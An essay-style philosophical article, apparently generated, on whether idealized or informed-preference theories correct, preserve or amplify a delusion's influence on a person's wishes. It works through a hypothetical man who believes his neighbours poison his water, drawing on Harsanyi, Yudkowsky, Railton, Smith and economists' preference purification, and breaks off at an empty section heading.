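# Whether idealized preferences amplify or correct delusional belief systems

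## Idealized preferences, delusions and the question between them

An idealized preference is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as having true beliefs or reasoning without error. Philosophers and economists use idealized preferences to say what is good for someone, what that person has reason to do, and what others should do on their behalf. A delusion, in psychiatry, is a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence and is not ordinary in the person's culture. When someone's wishes rest on a delusion, other people may try to act on what the person would want under better conditions, but it is unclear whether those conditions would remove the delusion's influence on the wishes, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it.

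### From actual to idealized preferences

Nineteenth-century utilitarians measured a person's good in pleasure and pain, but most economists since then have used preferences. The economist John Harsanyi called the resulting moral theory preference utilitarianism in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He argued that the older view had its psychology wrong, since someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. He went further in a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, arguing that people want actual love and success and would not settle for the illusion of them, even if they could never tell the difference.

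But people with false beliefs can prefer things that don't serve their goals. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly thinks drug B is and asks for it, though B would do very little against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi's solution is to look at Ron's informed preferences, meaning those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A, so his actual preference for B counts as mistaken. This judgment respects Ron's values, because he wants to get well and A is the best way to do it. The theory's drawback is that nobody can observe an informed preference. Ron shows his actual preference by asking for B, but someone else has to work out what he would ask for if he knew better.

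Several philosophers have held views of this kind, and they differ over what the better conditions are. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as whatever they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons, on which people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Theories that define a person's good in one of these ways are called informed-preference theories.

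Ron's mistake is easy to correct in imagination because little else about him depends on it. Suppose another man, Daniel, is 95% sure that his neighbours poison his tap water. There is no plot, and the water is safe, but he wants to sell his house, drinks only bottled water, and has made exposing the plot his life's work. Like Ron, Daniel wants things because of a false belief, but he has also organised his life around it.

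Harsanyi did set aside some preferences that come from mental illness, which he called spurious. His example is people who compulsively wash their hands many times a day, even though it goes against what they really want. Daniel, by contrast, drinks bottled water because he wants to stay healthy and believes the tap water would harm him, so on Harsanyi's scheme his preference looks mistaken in the same way as Ron's.

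But Harsanyi's examples suggest two ways to find out what an informed preference is. With Ron, the theorist supplies the medical fact and infers what he would choose. With a drug addict, another of his cases, Harsanyi lets the addict reflect carefully on the facts and accepts his conclusion as his informed preference, even if it is that he is better off keeping the habit. The two methods should agree for most people, but they may not for Daniel, because the second relies on his own reflection and he has the delusion.

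### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

The standard definition of a delusion comes from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The current edition, the DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting ...". *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation, points out that this broad definition could cover many religious beliefs and conspiracy theories.

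The glossary of the 2013 edition, the DSM-5, has a longer definition, which Sullivan-Bissett (2024) quotes in full in *Delusion*. It defines a delusion as a false belief that comes from incorrect inference about external reality and that the person holds on to despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A false belief that involves a value judgment is a delusion only if the judgment is "so extreme as to defy credibility".

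The value clause matters for Daniel because it means the diagnosis covers only part of what drives him. A psychiatrist can diagnose his belief about the water, but his conviction that exposing the plot is worth a whole life is a value judgment. If the plot were real, that judgment probably wouldn't defy credibility.

Critics have objected to nearly every part of the glossary definition, beginning with the word "false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists objections by the psychologist Max Coltheart, who asked whether a true belief could be a delusion if the person had no good reason for it. *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, a 2026 case report, describes such a case. The patient was certain for six years that a spouse was unfaithful, and treated small clues such as expenses and changes of routine as proof. Parts of the belief later turned out to be true. The report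 still finds grounds for the diagnosis, because the conviction went well beyond the evidence then available. The DSM's newer wording, with "fixed" in place of "false", can cover this patient. A theory of idealization that only replaces false beliefs with true ones has more trouble, because it would leave a true delusion unchanged.

Fixedness is also complicated. Sullivan-Bissett notes that some delusions are impossible to refute in practice, so there is no decisive proof for the person to resist. Other researchers think that people with delusions can respond to evidence. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes one version of this view, on which motives and strange experiences mask the ability. In Capgras delusion, for example, a man looks at his wife, doesn't feel what he usually feels, and concludes that an impostor has replaced her.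 The experience comes back every time he sees her, and each time it seems like fresh evidence. If Daniel's water tasted bitter to him every morning, he would be in a similar position.

Sullivan-Bissett reports a different criticism of the culture clause: nobody has explained why a belief should stop being a delusion because other people share it, and the clause rules out group delusions by definition. The clause is also fairly new. Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda (2020), in *Couldn't Delusion Be a Cultural Phenomenon*, reviewed psychiatry handbooks from the middle of the nineteenth century to the 1970s and found that most of their authors thought a culture could share a delusion.

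Philosophers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs. Some think they are imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs, and some people with delusions do not act on them. Daniel does act on his, so "belief" seems the right word in his case.

In *Conceptual Frameworks and Diagnostic Judgment*, Cavieres, Arriagada and colleagues (2026) gave eight psychiatrists in Valparaíso, Chile, three case descriptions, each written to fit a different definition of delusion. The psychiatrists agreed most about Carla, whose ideas were impossible and broke with shared reality. They were less sure about Marta, whose belief was false, fixed and unshared but could in principle have been true, and several wanted to follow her over time. They were least certain about Tomás, whose belief made some sense given his needs and circumstances. Eight interviews at one hospital cannot show how psychiatrists in general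 decide, but they suggest that the definition gives the least help with plausible delusions. Daniel's delusion is plausible, because neighbours could poison a water supply, so his case is closer to Marta's than to Carla's.

A delusion can also be part of a delusional system, a set of delusional beliefs that explain and support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the case of a woman who believed that a man loved her and was sending her messages through car license plates and the color purple. She also believed that enemies among her family, classmates and neighbours were keeping them apart. She took the license plates as proof of his love and blamed the enemies for his absence, so neither belief was easy to challenge alone.

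Two further terms describe the person rather than the belief. Insight is a patient's recognition that they are ill, that certain experiences belong to the illness, and that treatment may help. A patient can have one part of insight without the others, and may take medication because it helps with sleep while still holding a delusion about the neighbours. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate or weigh, and reason about the information needed for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice, though legal tests differ between jurisdictions. Daniel might therefore lack capacity to decide about selling his house but have it for a knee operation. Research on reasoning makes this plausible. Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2020), in *Derationalizing Delusions*, conclude from earlier studies that most people with delusions have no general problem with rationality and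 reach ordinary conclusions on matters that the delusion does not touch.

### Faith, conspiracy belief and fanaticism

Many beliefs that no doctor would treat resemble delusions in some way. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* observes that it is not unusual to form beliefs that conflict with the evidence, and that mentally healthy people also hold the kinds of belief that patients with delusions hold. Irrationality alone therefore does not distinguish these patients from healthy people.

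The usual test for a delusion is whether other people share the belief. Ordinary religious faith does not count as one, since believers learn the doctrine from a community. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a reference for clinicians, also urges caution about calling religious beliefs delusional, because nobody can establish the truth of many of them with reasonable certainty. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* (2020) points out that it is much easier to find people who agree that the Messiah will come again than people who agree that you are the Messiah. Delusions also tend to be about the person who has them, as in the second case.

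Belief in conspiracy theories is also common. *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019) cites a national survey in which half of the US population believed at least one. These theories typically attribute an important public event to a powerful group's secret plot, whereas Daniel believes in a plot that has one victim and takes place in his kitchen.

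Ideological fanatics also share their cause with others, but the cause takes up far more of their lives. Some psychiatrists describe their convictions as overvalued ideas. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* defines these as rigid, preoccupying beliefs that others in the person's culture or subculture share, and that the person amplifies and defends rather than resisting them as one would an obsession. Daniel's belief fits this description fairly well, except that others don't share it. The DSM-5 glossary instead defines an overvalued idea as an unreasonable, unshared belief that the person can admit may be untrue. Daniel is 95% sure, so he can presumably admit this, which makes him a borderline case on a strict reading. But conviction also fluctuates in clinical delusions, and his belief has so far not changed despite the evidence against it, which is the feature that matters for idealization.

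Real cases do not always fall on one side. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The first psychiatrists to examine him diagnosed schizophrenia with delusions, but a second evaluation found that his politics matched those of right-wing racist groups. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* recounts that he had also claimed to be commander of the Knights Templar and the future regent of Norway, and there was no sign that anyone shared those beliefs. A person can apparently have delusions as part of an ideology that others share. The same paper describes "gang stalking", some people's belief that they personally are the targets of organised surveillance and mind control. Individually, these beliefs look like textbook paranoid delusions, but the people who hold them have found each other online and now have a subculture that agrees with them.

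Bell and colleagues propose testing how a belief responds to its social surroundings, which is a better test than counting fellow believers. Healthy people can pick up extraordinary beliefs from one another. In one episode, members of a community came to believe that a "phantom anaesthetist" was gassing them. Such outbreaks can involve thousands of people, but they usually end within weeks, as the community loses interest. Delusions are less sensitive to what other people think, although Bell and colleagues point out that they are mostly about other people, with persecution the most common theme. By this test, Daniel would count as deluded even if he found an online forum that agreed with him, provided that his belief did not depend on the forum.

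Whether any of these differences makes delusions alone pathological is disputed. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett argue that none does. They compare single-theme delusions with conspiracy beliefs, looking at what triggers them, the reasoning biases involved and the influence of other people. They find no good reason to call one kind of belief pathological and the other normal, and conclude that neither should count as a pathology of belief. Clinicians rarely judge a belief by its content alone. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, they also ask how strong the conviction is, how much of the person's mental life it occupies, whether it impairs functioning, and whether the person has other signs of psychosis.

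Whether a belief is labeled a delusion probably matters less for idealized preferences than how strongly it resists evidence and how much of the person's values rests on it. Fanatics' beliefs can have both features. Arguments about Daniel may therefore apply to some people who have no psychiatric diagnosis, though not to most religious believers or to someone with a passing suspicion about the Moon landings.

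### What idealizing Daniel could mean

"What would Daniel want under better conditions?" could mean several different things until we specify the kind of idealization. At least eight different operations are called idealization or serve a similar purpose in practice.

| Operation | What it involves | The question about Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing beliefs | Keep the person's values and substitute true beliefs for false ones | What would he choose if he knew that the water was safe? |
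| Consulting an advisor | Imagine an improved version of the person who advises the actual one | What would a Daniel without the delusion want for the Daniel who has it? |
| Giving evidence | Present the facts and let the person revise their own views | What would he want after reading laboratory tests of his water? |
| Reasoning longer | Allow more time and demand more consistency, from the same starting point | What would he conclude after a year of careful thought? |
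| Extrapolating toward a wished-for self | Change the person in the directions they would like to change | What would he want if he were the man he wishes to be? |
| Restoring capacity | Treat the illness, or go by what the person wanted when well | What would he say after recovering? |
| Inferring preferences by machine | Let an AI system estimate what a user wants from what the user says and does | What would a system conclude from his searches and purchases? |
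| Feeding the result back | Let the system act on its estimate, observe the response and estimate again | What happens to his wishes once the system starts serving them? |

Each operation changes something about Daniel, or about what others know of him, but must leave something else unchanged for the result to still be *his* preference. The delusion may lie in the part that changes, the part that stays, or often both.

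An operation can have four results. It corrects a preference if the idealized preference no longer depends on the delusion, even if its content stays the same. For example, if an idealized Daniel still wanted to sell his house, but only to live nearer to his work, his preference would have been corrected. An operation preserves the delusion's influence if the idealized preference still depends on it, as when Daniel still wants bottled water because of the neighbours.

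Idealization amplifies the delusion's influence if the idealized preference follows the delusion more confidently, consistently or effectively than the original preference did. Daniel could go from 95% sure to 99% sure. He could also stay at 95% but work out a much better plan for exposing the neighbours, which would be amplification too. Finally, the result is undefined if the idealized preference has no unique content. Suppose Daniel's life's work disappears along with his belief in the plot. He might then have wanted to restore furniture or to campaign for clean rivers, and there may be no fact about which he would have chosen.

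These results apply to single preferences, not to Daniel as a whole. The same operation could correct his wish to sell the house and leave his preference about his life's work undefined. "Correct" also does not mean that he ends up better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has believed for many years that they are a famous television broadcaster and then comes to accept that they have been mentally unwell. That realization can lead to low self-esteem, depression and thoughts of suicide.

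## Replacing a person's false beliefs with true ones

The most direct way to idealize a preference, called belief substitution, is to keep the person's values, replace their false beliefs with true ones, and work out what they would then choose. Harsanyi dealt with Ron and his pneumonia this way. The method assumes that we can change someone's beliefs without changing their values. This is easy for much of what Daniel wants, but it may be impossible for his life's work.

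### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would go wrong if someone handed Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for A only because he guessed that it held the diamond. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

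All four descriptions fit Fred, but they don't all fit Daniel. If Daniel sells his house and moves to another town, he will probably feel relieved. He may believe the move saved his life, and he may never feel disappointment or regret. But he wanted a safe home, moved only because he thought his tap water was dangerous, and would have stayed if he had known it was safe. Belief substitution can therefore find mistakes that the person would never notice, which makes it useful with delusions but also makes its results hard to check.

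In his earlier paper, where he called informed preferences "true preferences", Harsanyi listed false beliefs, careless logic and strong emotion as sources of mistaken preferences. As with Ron, he judged such mistakes by the person's own wants, a principle he called "preference autonomy". Belief substitution deals only with the false beliefs, and Daniel may well have strong emotions too.

### Daniel's house in numbers

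Decision theory gives a standard way to do the calculation. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every state *s* that the world might be in, of the probability of that state times the utility of taking the action in it:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here P stands for the person's beliefs and *u* for their values, and a rational person takes the action with the highest total. Belief substitution replaces P with better-informed probabilities, P\*, and leaves *u* as it was:

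EU\*(*a*) = Σ P\*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose Daniel is deciding whether to stay in his house or move. If he stays, he loses 100 units of utility if the water is poisoned, since he doubts that bottled water can protect him forever, and none if it isn't. If he moves, he loses 30 units either way. Daniel puts the probability of poison at 0.95. Suppose the better-informed probability is 0.001, which allows for the small chance that somebody has tampered with the supply.

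| Probability of poison | Value of staying | Value of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (Daniel's own) | −95 | −30 | Move |
| 0.001 (substituted) | −0.1 | −30 | Stay |

Daniel's wish to move is a derived preference, meaning he holds it only because of a belief about what moving will lead to. Belief substitution corrects this preference without changing his values. He still thinks living with poisoned water would be more than three times as bad as moving.

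The exact probability of poison hardly matters for the decision about the house, because staying is better than moving at any probability below 30%. It does matter for small precautions. Suppose that buying bottled water has a value of −1 for Daniel, counting both money and bother, and that drinking poisoned tap water has a value of −100. Bottled water is then worth buying whenever the probability of poison is above 1%. Someone who put the true probability at 2% would conclude that an idealized Daniel stays in his house and keeps buying bottled water. The exact probability also matters when the stakes are very high. If Daniel gave poisoning a value of −50,000, staying would have a value of −50 even at a probability of 0.001, and he would move. It is hard to say whether that preference still depends on the delusion, because he might never have chosen such an extreme figure before he became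 afraid.

The result also depends on who supplies the probabilities, because the method corrects a delusion only if the person applying it doesn't share that delusion. Harsanyi admits in a note that nobody has direct access to correct information. Anyone who works out another person's informed preferences must rely on the best information they have themselves, so two people with different information may reach different answers about the same person. Someone who works out his own informed preferences uses the information he already has, so his informed preferences match his actual ones. If Daniel applied belief substitution to himself, he would use 0.95 and decide to move. His doctor would use 0.001, but a sister who shared the delusion would agree with Daniel.

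That person also has to replace Daniel's connected beliefs together, because any left in place could preserve the delusion's influence on his choice. If Daniel has a delusional system, he may also believe that his neighbours hate him and that the police protect them. If we changed only his belief about the water, he might conclude that the neighbours had switched to gas, and he would still want to move.

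Neither author thinks that other people may simply impose the result. Harsanyi would allow coercion only where people would otherwise do themselves "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously harm bystanders. But he thinks others are generally free to withhold their help, as when someone refuses to buy an alcoholic another drink. Yudkowsky advises people not to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and to accept Fred's disagreement if he has heard the argument. By these standards, Daniel's friends may refuse to help him pack, but they may not stop him from leaving.

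### Values that need the belief

Daniel's wish to expose the plot is different from his wish to move. Suppose that exposing the plot has a utility of 200 for him if it exists, and that campaigning has a utility of −20 whether or not it exists. At his own probability of 0.95, the campaign's expected utility is 170. At 0.001 it is −19.8, so an idealized Daniel would give the campaign up. To work out what he would do instead, we need his utilities for other ways of living, and he may never have formed any, because he has been occupied with the plot for years.

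This would be less of a problem if the campaign were only a means to safety, since an idealized Daniel would know that he was already safe. But means can become ends, a process Harsanyi calls "transmutation". His example is an engineering student who learns mathematics because it is useful and comes to find it interesting in itself. Daniel may have started watching his neighbours to protect his health, and by now the investigation may be his reason for getting up in the morning. If so, it has become a belief-dependent value, something he values for its own sake but which makes sense only if there is a plot.

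When someone's informed preferences are unclear, Harsanyi suggests looking at what other people want. He thinks people share much the same basic desires, including good health, friendship, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments, so an idealized Daniel would probably want to accomplish something. But Harsanyi also thinks people differ greatly in how they rank and satisfy these desires, so we can't infer from this whether Daniel would restore furniture or campaign for clean rivers.

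A more sweeping objection is that belief substitution requires separating a person's values from their beliefs, which can't be done for anyone. Most goals rest on beliefs, which rest on further beliefs. If we keep removing them, we eventually reach biological drives, which animals have too. Yet a person's beliefs, memories and hopes are a large part of what others love in them, so an identical twin can't replace someone who has died. On this view, if we serve the wishes that remain after the beliefs are removed, we are no longer serving the same person.

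This objection goes too far as a general claim, because belief substitution removes only false beliefs. A widow's grief depends on what she believes about her husband, but if he really was kind and funny, she keeps those beliefs. The objection is much stronger for people whose false beliefs support most of what they care about. The website *Time Cube*, for example, claimed that each day is really four simultaneous days. If someone's work, sense of importance and quarrels with other people all come from a theory like that, removing it may leave little of their values and no principled way to choose among the people they might have been.

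Defenders of idealization can reply that values are separable from false beliefs to varying degrees. Most people have at least some values that would survive the loss of their false beliefs, and there is a fairly clear way to help many of them. In harder cases, a helper could start by talking to the person and separating their values from their false beliefs where possible. Defenders can also say that it is too early to predict what idealization would do to such people, since nobody has yet fully specified the procedure.

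Another reply is that we should look for the line between beliefs and values in the procedure, not in the person. If we had a precise rule for making people better informed, we could apply it to everything we knew about Daniel and get an answer, even if his mind didn't divide neatly into beliefs and values. But two rules might both seem reasonable and give different answers. If nothing about Daniel favours one rule over the other, choosing a rule means choosing his preference for him.

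Some people would also lose something good along with the false belief. Ayob's *Delusions and Personal Autonomy* describes a man who believes that trees speak to him and, as a result, feels a communion with the natural world. He wholeheartedly endorses this feeling, and he may be unable to keep it without the belief. Ayob uses the case to explain the philosopher Adrienne Martin's view that a person who can't revise a belief in light of evidence can still be autonomous, so long as their actions fit their values. Martin's *Tales Publicly Allowed* (2007) draws a similar distinction in medicine. Martin thinks that a patient whose beliefs prevent her from understanding her medical needs probably lacks decision-making capacity, but isn't necessarily incompetent.

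Belief substitution is supposed to leave people's values unchanged, but here it may take away the value that matters most to the man. Ayob argues that putting responsiveness to evidence above everything else, including personal fulfilment and a sense of meaning, is itself a value judgment. Someone who replaces the man's belief for his own good may be making that judgment for him.

Harsanyi would probably answer that the man wants real communion and would not settle for an illusion of it. But he does not dismiss pleasures that come from false beliefs. He says that a person's own informed preferences must determine how much these pleasures count, and he presumes they will count for less than pleasures with a true basis. Appealing to the man's informed preferences helps only if he has some view about communion with silent trees, and he may have none.

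He might also keep the feeling after losing the belief. Yudkowsky imagines someone named Fred who hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred later realizes that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing. The man in Ayob's example might likewise still love the woods after he stops believing that the trees speak, or he might stop going there. Both outcomes fit what we know about him now.

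### Preference purification in economics

Economists have also tried to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines several of these attempts. One, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is very close to belief substitution. They infer a person's beliefs from the bets the person takes and compare those beliefs with the actual frequencies. They count any difference as a mistake and work out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs.

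Other economists apply the idea to choices that depend on something apparently irrelevant. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It seems irrational for the wording to make so much difference, but it is unclear which figure is the mistake.

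Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no answer to what a person would prefer once their errors were corrected. In their view, attempts to "purify" preferences treat each person as an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test this picture with Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all the information ever published. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that knowledge doesn't settle which is better, he makes no error of reasoning by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently.

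They do accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to choose the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume they would prefer to pay less. Daniel's wish to move is close to this case, because whether there is poison in his water doesn't depend on how he looks at it. His choice of a new life's work is more like the cafeteria, because even with SuperReasoner's powers, he might take up furniture or rivers depending on which leaflet arrived first.

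The term "preference purification" comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of the method. As Infante and colleagues explain, he defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation". Someone who prefers one thing to another ranks it higher after considering everything they take to be relevant. On this account, preferences are more like judgments than feelings, and they can be mistaken, for example when they rest on false beliefs. Hausman (2023) has since defended the definition against several critics.

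This definition explains why Daniel's wish to move can be wrong, but it also means that his beliefs are already part of the preference. To correct it, we have to go back to what he cares about, such as his safety and his home, and rank the options again, rather than add true beliefs to the existing preference. Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning will always produce a complete ranking, so his account allows gaps like the one in Daniel's plans.

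Hausman also replies to the argument about the inner rational agent. He thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that he would rather have fruit, without supposing an inner agent. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe also cares about small pleasures and being spontaneous. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought only enough money for fruit. We could ask Joe which of these moments represents his true self, but his answer might depend on where we asked him.

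Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by arguing that it needs no inner rational agent if we understand rationality as structural rather than procedural. Structural rationality usually means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the inner-agent objection and four others, including the objection that reconstructing the preferences isn't feasible. Beck's approach suits Daniel's wish to move, which clashes with his other attitudes once we assume that the water is safe. It helps less with his life's work, because a life spent on either furniture or rivers could fit everything else he cares about.

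### The Fred who won't consider being wrong

The Fred who asked for box A would presumably have welcomed a correction. Yudkowsky also describes a stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong about this sort of thing, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled".

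Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to mean that a person's wishes contradict each other. His example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. He distinguishes this from "spread", where nobody can predict what the person would want. Stubborn Fred's wishes conflict because he wants the diamond but won't let anyone plan for his being wrong. Giving him box B overrides his refusal, but he will be indignant if we give him box A.

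Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. But his refusal reflects both a mistake about the boxes and a wish about how other people should treat his mistakes, and correcting one fact doesn't tell us whether he would give up that wish in other cases.

Is Daniel muddled too? He is 95% sure of the plot, so he can probably consider being wrong. If he said, "If the water turned out to be safe, I'd want to stay", he would be endorsing the result of belief substitution in advance. If he refused to discuss the possibility, he would be more like stubborn Fred, but perhaps without the bewilderment. Fred has to open the box eventually, whereas Daniel could decide that his neighbours had bribed the laboratory that tested his water. Someone who can explain away every surprise doesn't strictly fit Yudkowsky's description of muddle, though getting his agreement would be even harder.

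Daniel's choice of a new life's work has the other problem, spread. Yudkowsky thinks that when there is too much muddle or spread, an AI acting on humanity's combined wishes should leave the problem open or shut itself down safely rather than guess. For Daniel, the equivalent would be to admit that we don't know what he would want and leave him free to find out.

### Which of Daniel's preferences change

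Some of Daniel's preferences may still reflect the delusion after we replace all his false beliefs. After years of believing in the plot, he may hate his neighbours. If the hatred depends on his belief that they poisoned him, it should disappear with that belief. But if he has come to want them to suffer for its own sake, his utilities will include that wish, and replacing his beliefs doesn't change his utilities. Harsanyi would exclude malice when working out what is best for society, even if it were among a person's true preferences. That would protect the neighbours, but it wouldn't correct Daniel's preferences.

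Belief substitution works best when a person's existing values already settle what they would want if the belief were false. Daniel liked his house before he feared the water, so we can say that he would stay and, for the same reason, that he would cancel the security cameras and stop paying a private detective. The result is undefined when his values don't settle the question. Suppose he has started a support group for people who think someone is poisoning them, and its members are now his only friends. He has never had to ask himself whether he values them as friends or as allies against the poisoners, so there may be no fact about whether he would still want to see them.

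## Asking an advisor who does not share the delusion

Any plan for Daniel has to work for a man who is 95% sure that his neighbours are poisoning him, so what he would choose if he knew that the water was safe does not settle what is best for him now. Ideal-advisor theories deal with this by imagining an improved version of the same person, who has true beliefs and reasons well. In these theories, what the improved version wants for the actual person determines what is good for that person, or what that person has reason to do.

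### What the advisor wants for Daniel

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Peter Railton's definition of a person's good from *Facts and Values* (1986). Railton imagines the person "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", free of errors in his thinking, and good at choosing means to his ends. The person's good is what this improved version of him would want him to want or pursue in his actual situation.

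Michael Smith's parallel theory, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is about reasons for action. His *Internal Reasons* (1995) distinguishes two ways of using an improved self, the example model and the advice model. Jurjako's *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026) retells Smith's example of a squash player who loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. On the example model, the player should do what a fully rational version of himself would do, which is to walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player got that close, he might hit the winner. On the advice model, the rational version knows this and wants the actual player to leave the court.

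The two models can also give different answers about Daniel's house. Under belief substitution, staying had a value of −0.1 and moving −30, so a Daniel without the delusion would stay. An advisor also has to consider what staying would be like for Daniel, who has the delusion. Suppose that living there in fear lowers his utility by 40 units, whatever is in the water.

| Who will live with the decision | Value of staying | Value of moving |
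|---|---|---|
| Daniel without the delusion | −0.1 | −30 |
| Daniel with the delusion | −40.1 | −30 |

The advisor would want the actual Daniel to move if moving would end his fear. But Daniel might come to suspect his new neighbours too. If the chance of that is *q*, moving has a value of −30 − 40*q*, which is worse than staying when *q* is above roughly one in four.

An advisor who knows there is no plot may therefore recommend exactly what Daniel already wants. This still counts as correcting the preference, because the advisor's wish depends on Daniel having the delusion, not on the delusion being true. If treatment could end the fear with fewer downsides, the advisor would no longer recommend moving, but Daniel would still want to get away from the poison.

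### The reason to see a psychiatrist

Daniel also has a reason to see a psychiatrist, because he has a delusion. A Daniel without the delusion would not need the appointment. If we went by what an improved Daniel would do himself, we would conclude that the actual Daniel has no reason to go.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) quotes Robert Johnson's explanation from *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999). Roughly, a theorist says that people have a reason to do something only if they would want to do it under better conditions, and overlooks that those conditions can remove that desire. The same problem can arise with ordinary ignorance. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants gin and is about to drink from a glass that contains petrol. He has good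 reason to find out what is in the glass, but a version of him who already knew would not bother.

The advice model avoids the fallacy, since an advisor who doesn't need a psychiatrist can still want Daniel to see one. But Johnson thinks it loses the connection that internalists about reasons, such as Smith and Williams, require between a person's reasons and what could motivate that person. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) quotes an earlier paper in which Johnson objects that the model connects reasons only to advice. If Daniel's rational self wants Daniel to do certain things, this "does not imply that anyone at all desires to do those things". Daniel can't act on the fact that he has a delusion because he doesn't think he has one, and his rational self can't act on it because that self has no delusion.

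Sobel makes a similar point in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*. He calls a reason "fragile" if the actual person has it but the ideally informed version lacks it. Robertson replies that internalism can allow for such reasons. It requires only that in some possible situation the person acts on the consideration after reasoning soundly about the matter in hand, even if he is not fully informed. Someone who realises that he is ignorant can go to the library for that reason. Similarly, Daniel's conviction might weaken one morning, and he might make an appointment because he suspects that he is ill.

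Robertson's example is harder. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have a reason to take it, yet no soundly deliberating version of her would want to. An advisor could still want the actual Emma to take the pill, so the advice model fits the intuition that she has a reason to. It is less clear whether Williams's view can, though Robertson leaves open whether the example refutes him. Daniel is in a better position than Emma, because most people with delusions can reason normally about other things.

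Tubert tries to restore the connection with motivation by limiting what an advisor can advise. A friend wouldn't advise someone to get to work by flapping their arms, and Tubert thinks an advisor must likewise consider which reasons the person can recognise and respond to. Oddly, this means that Daniel would have fewer reasons to get help the more firmly he held his delusion. If it made him completely unable to accept that he was ill, his illness would give him no reason to see a psychiatrist.

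Philip Pettit and Smith would avoid this by allowing some reasons that a person cannot recognise, which they call external reasons. Tubert answers that allowing such reasons conflicts with the squash example, where the advisor tells the player to leave because he cannot control his temper, so it would be inconsistent to ignore his other incapacities. For Tubert, a person is able to act for a reason if there is a possible world in which they do so in the same circumstances. Daniel may fail this test if the circumstances include how firmly he holds the belief now, but he probably passes if they include only his general capacity to change his mind.

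Even on the strict reading, an advisor could look for reasons that Daniel already accepts. Daniel may be sleeping badly, or want to reassure a friend. He also gives a 5% chance to there being no plot. Suppose he would lose 2 units in time and embarrassment by going to an appointment, and would gain 100 if he turned out to be ill. With his own 5% estimate, the expected gain is 5 units, which is more than the 2 he would lose. He could accept this argument and still believe in the plot.

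### Which of Daniel's wishes the advisor keeps

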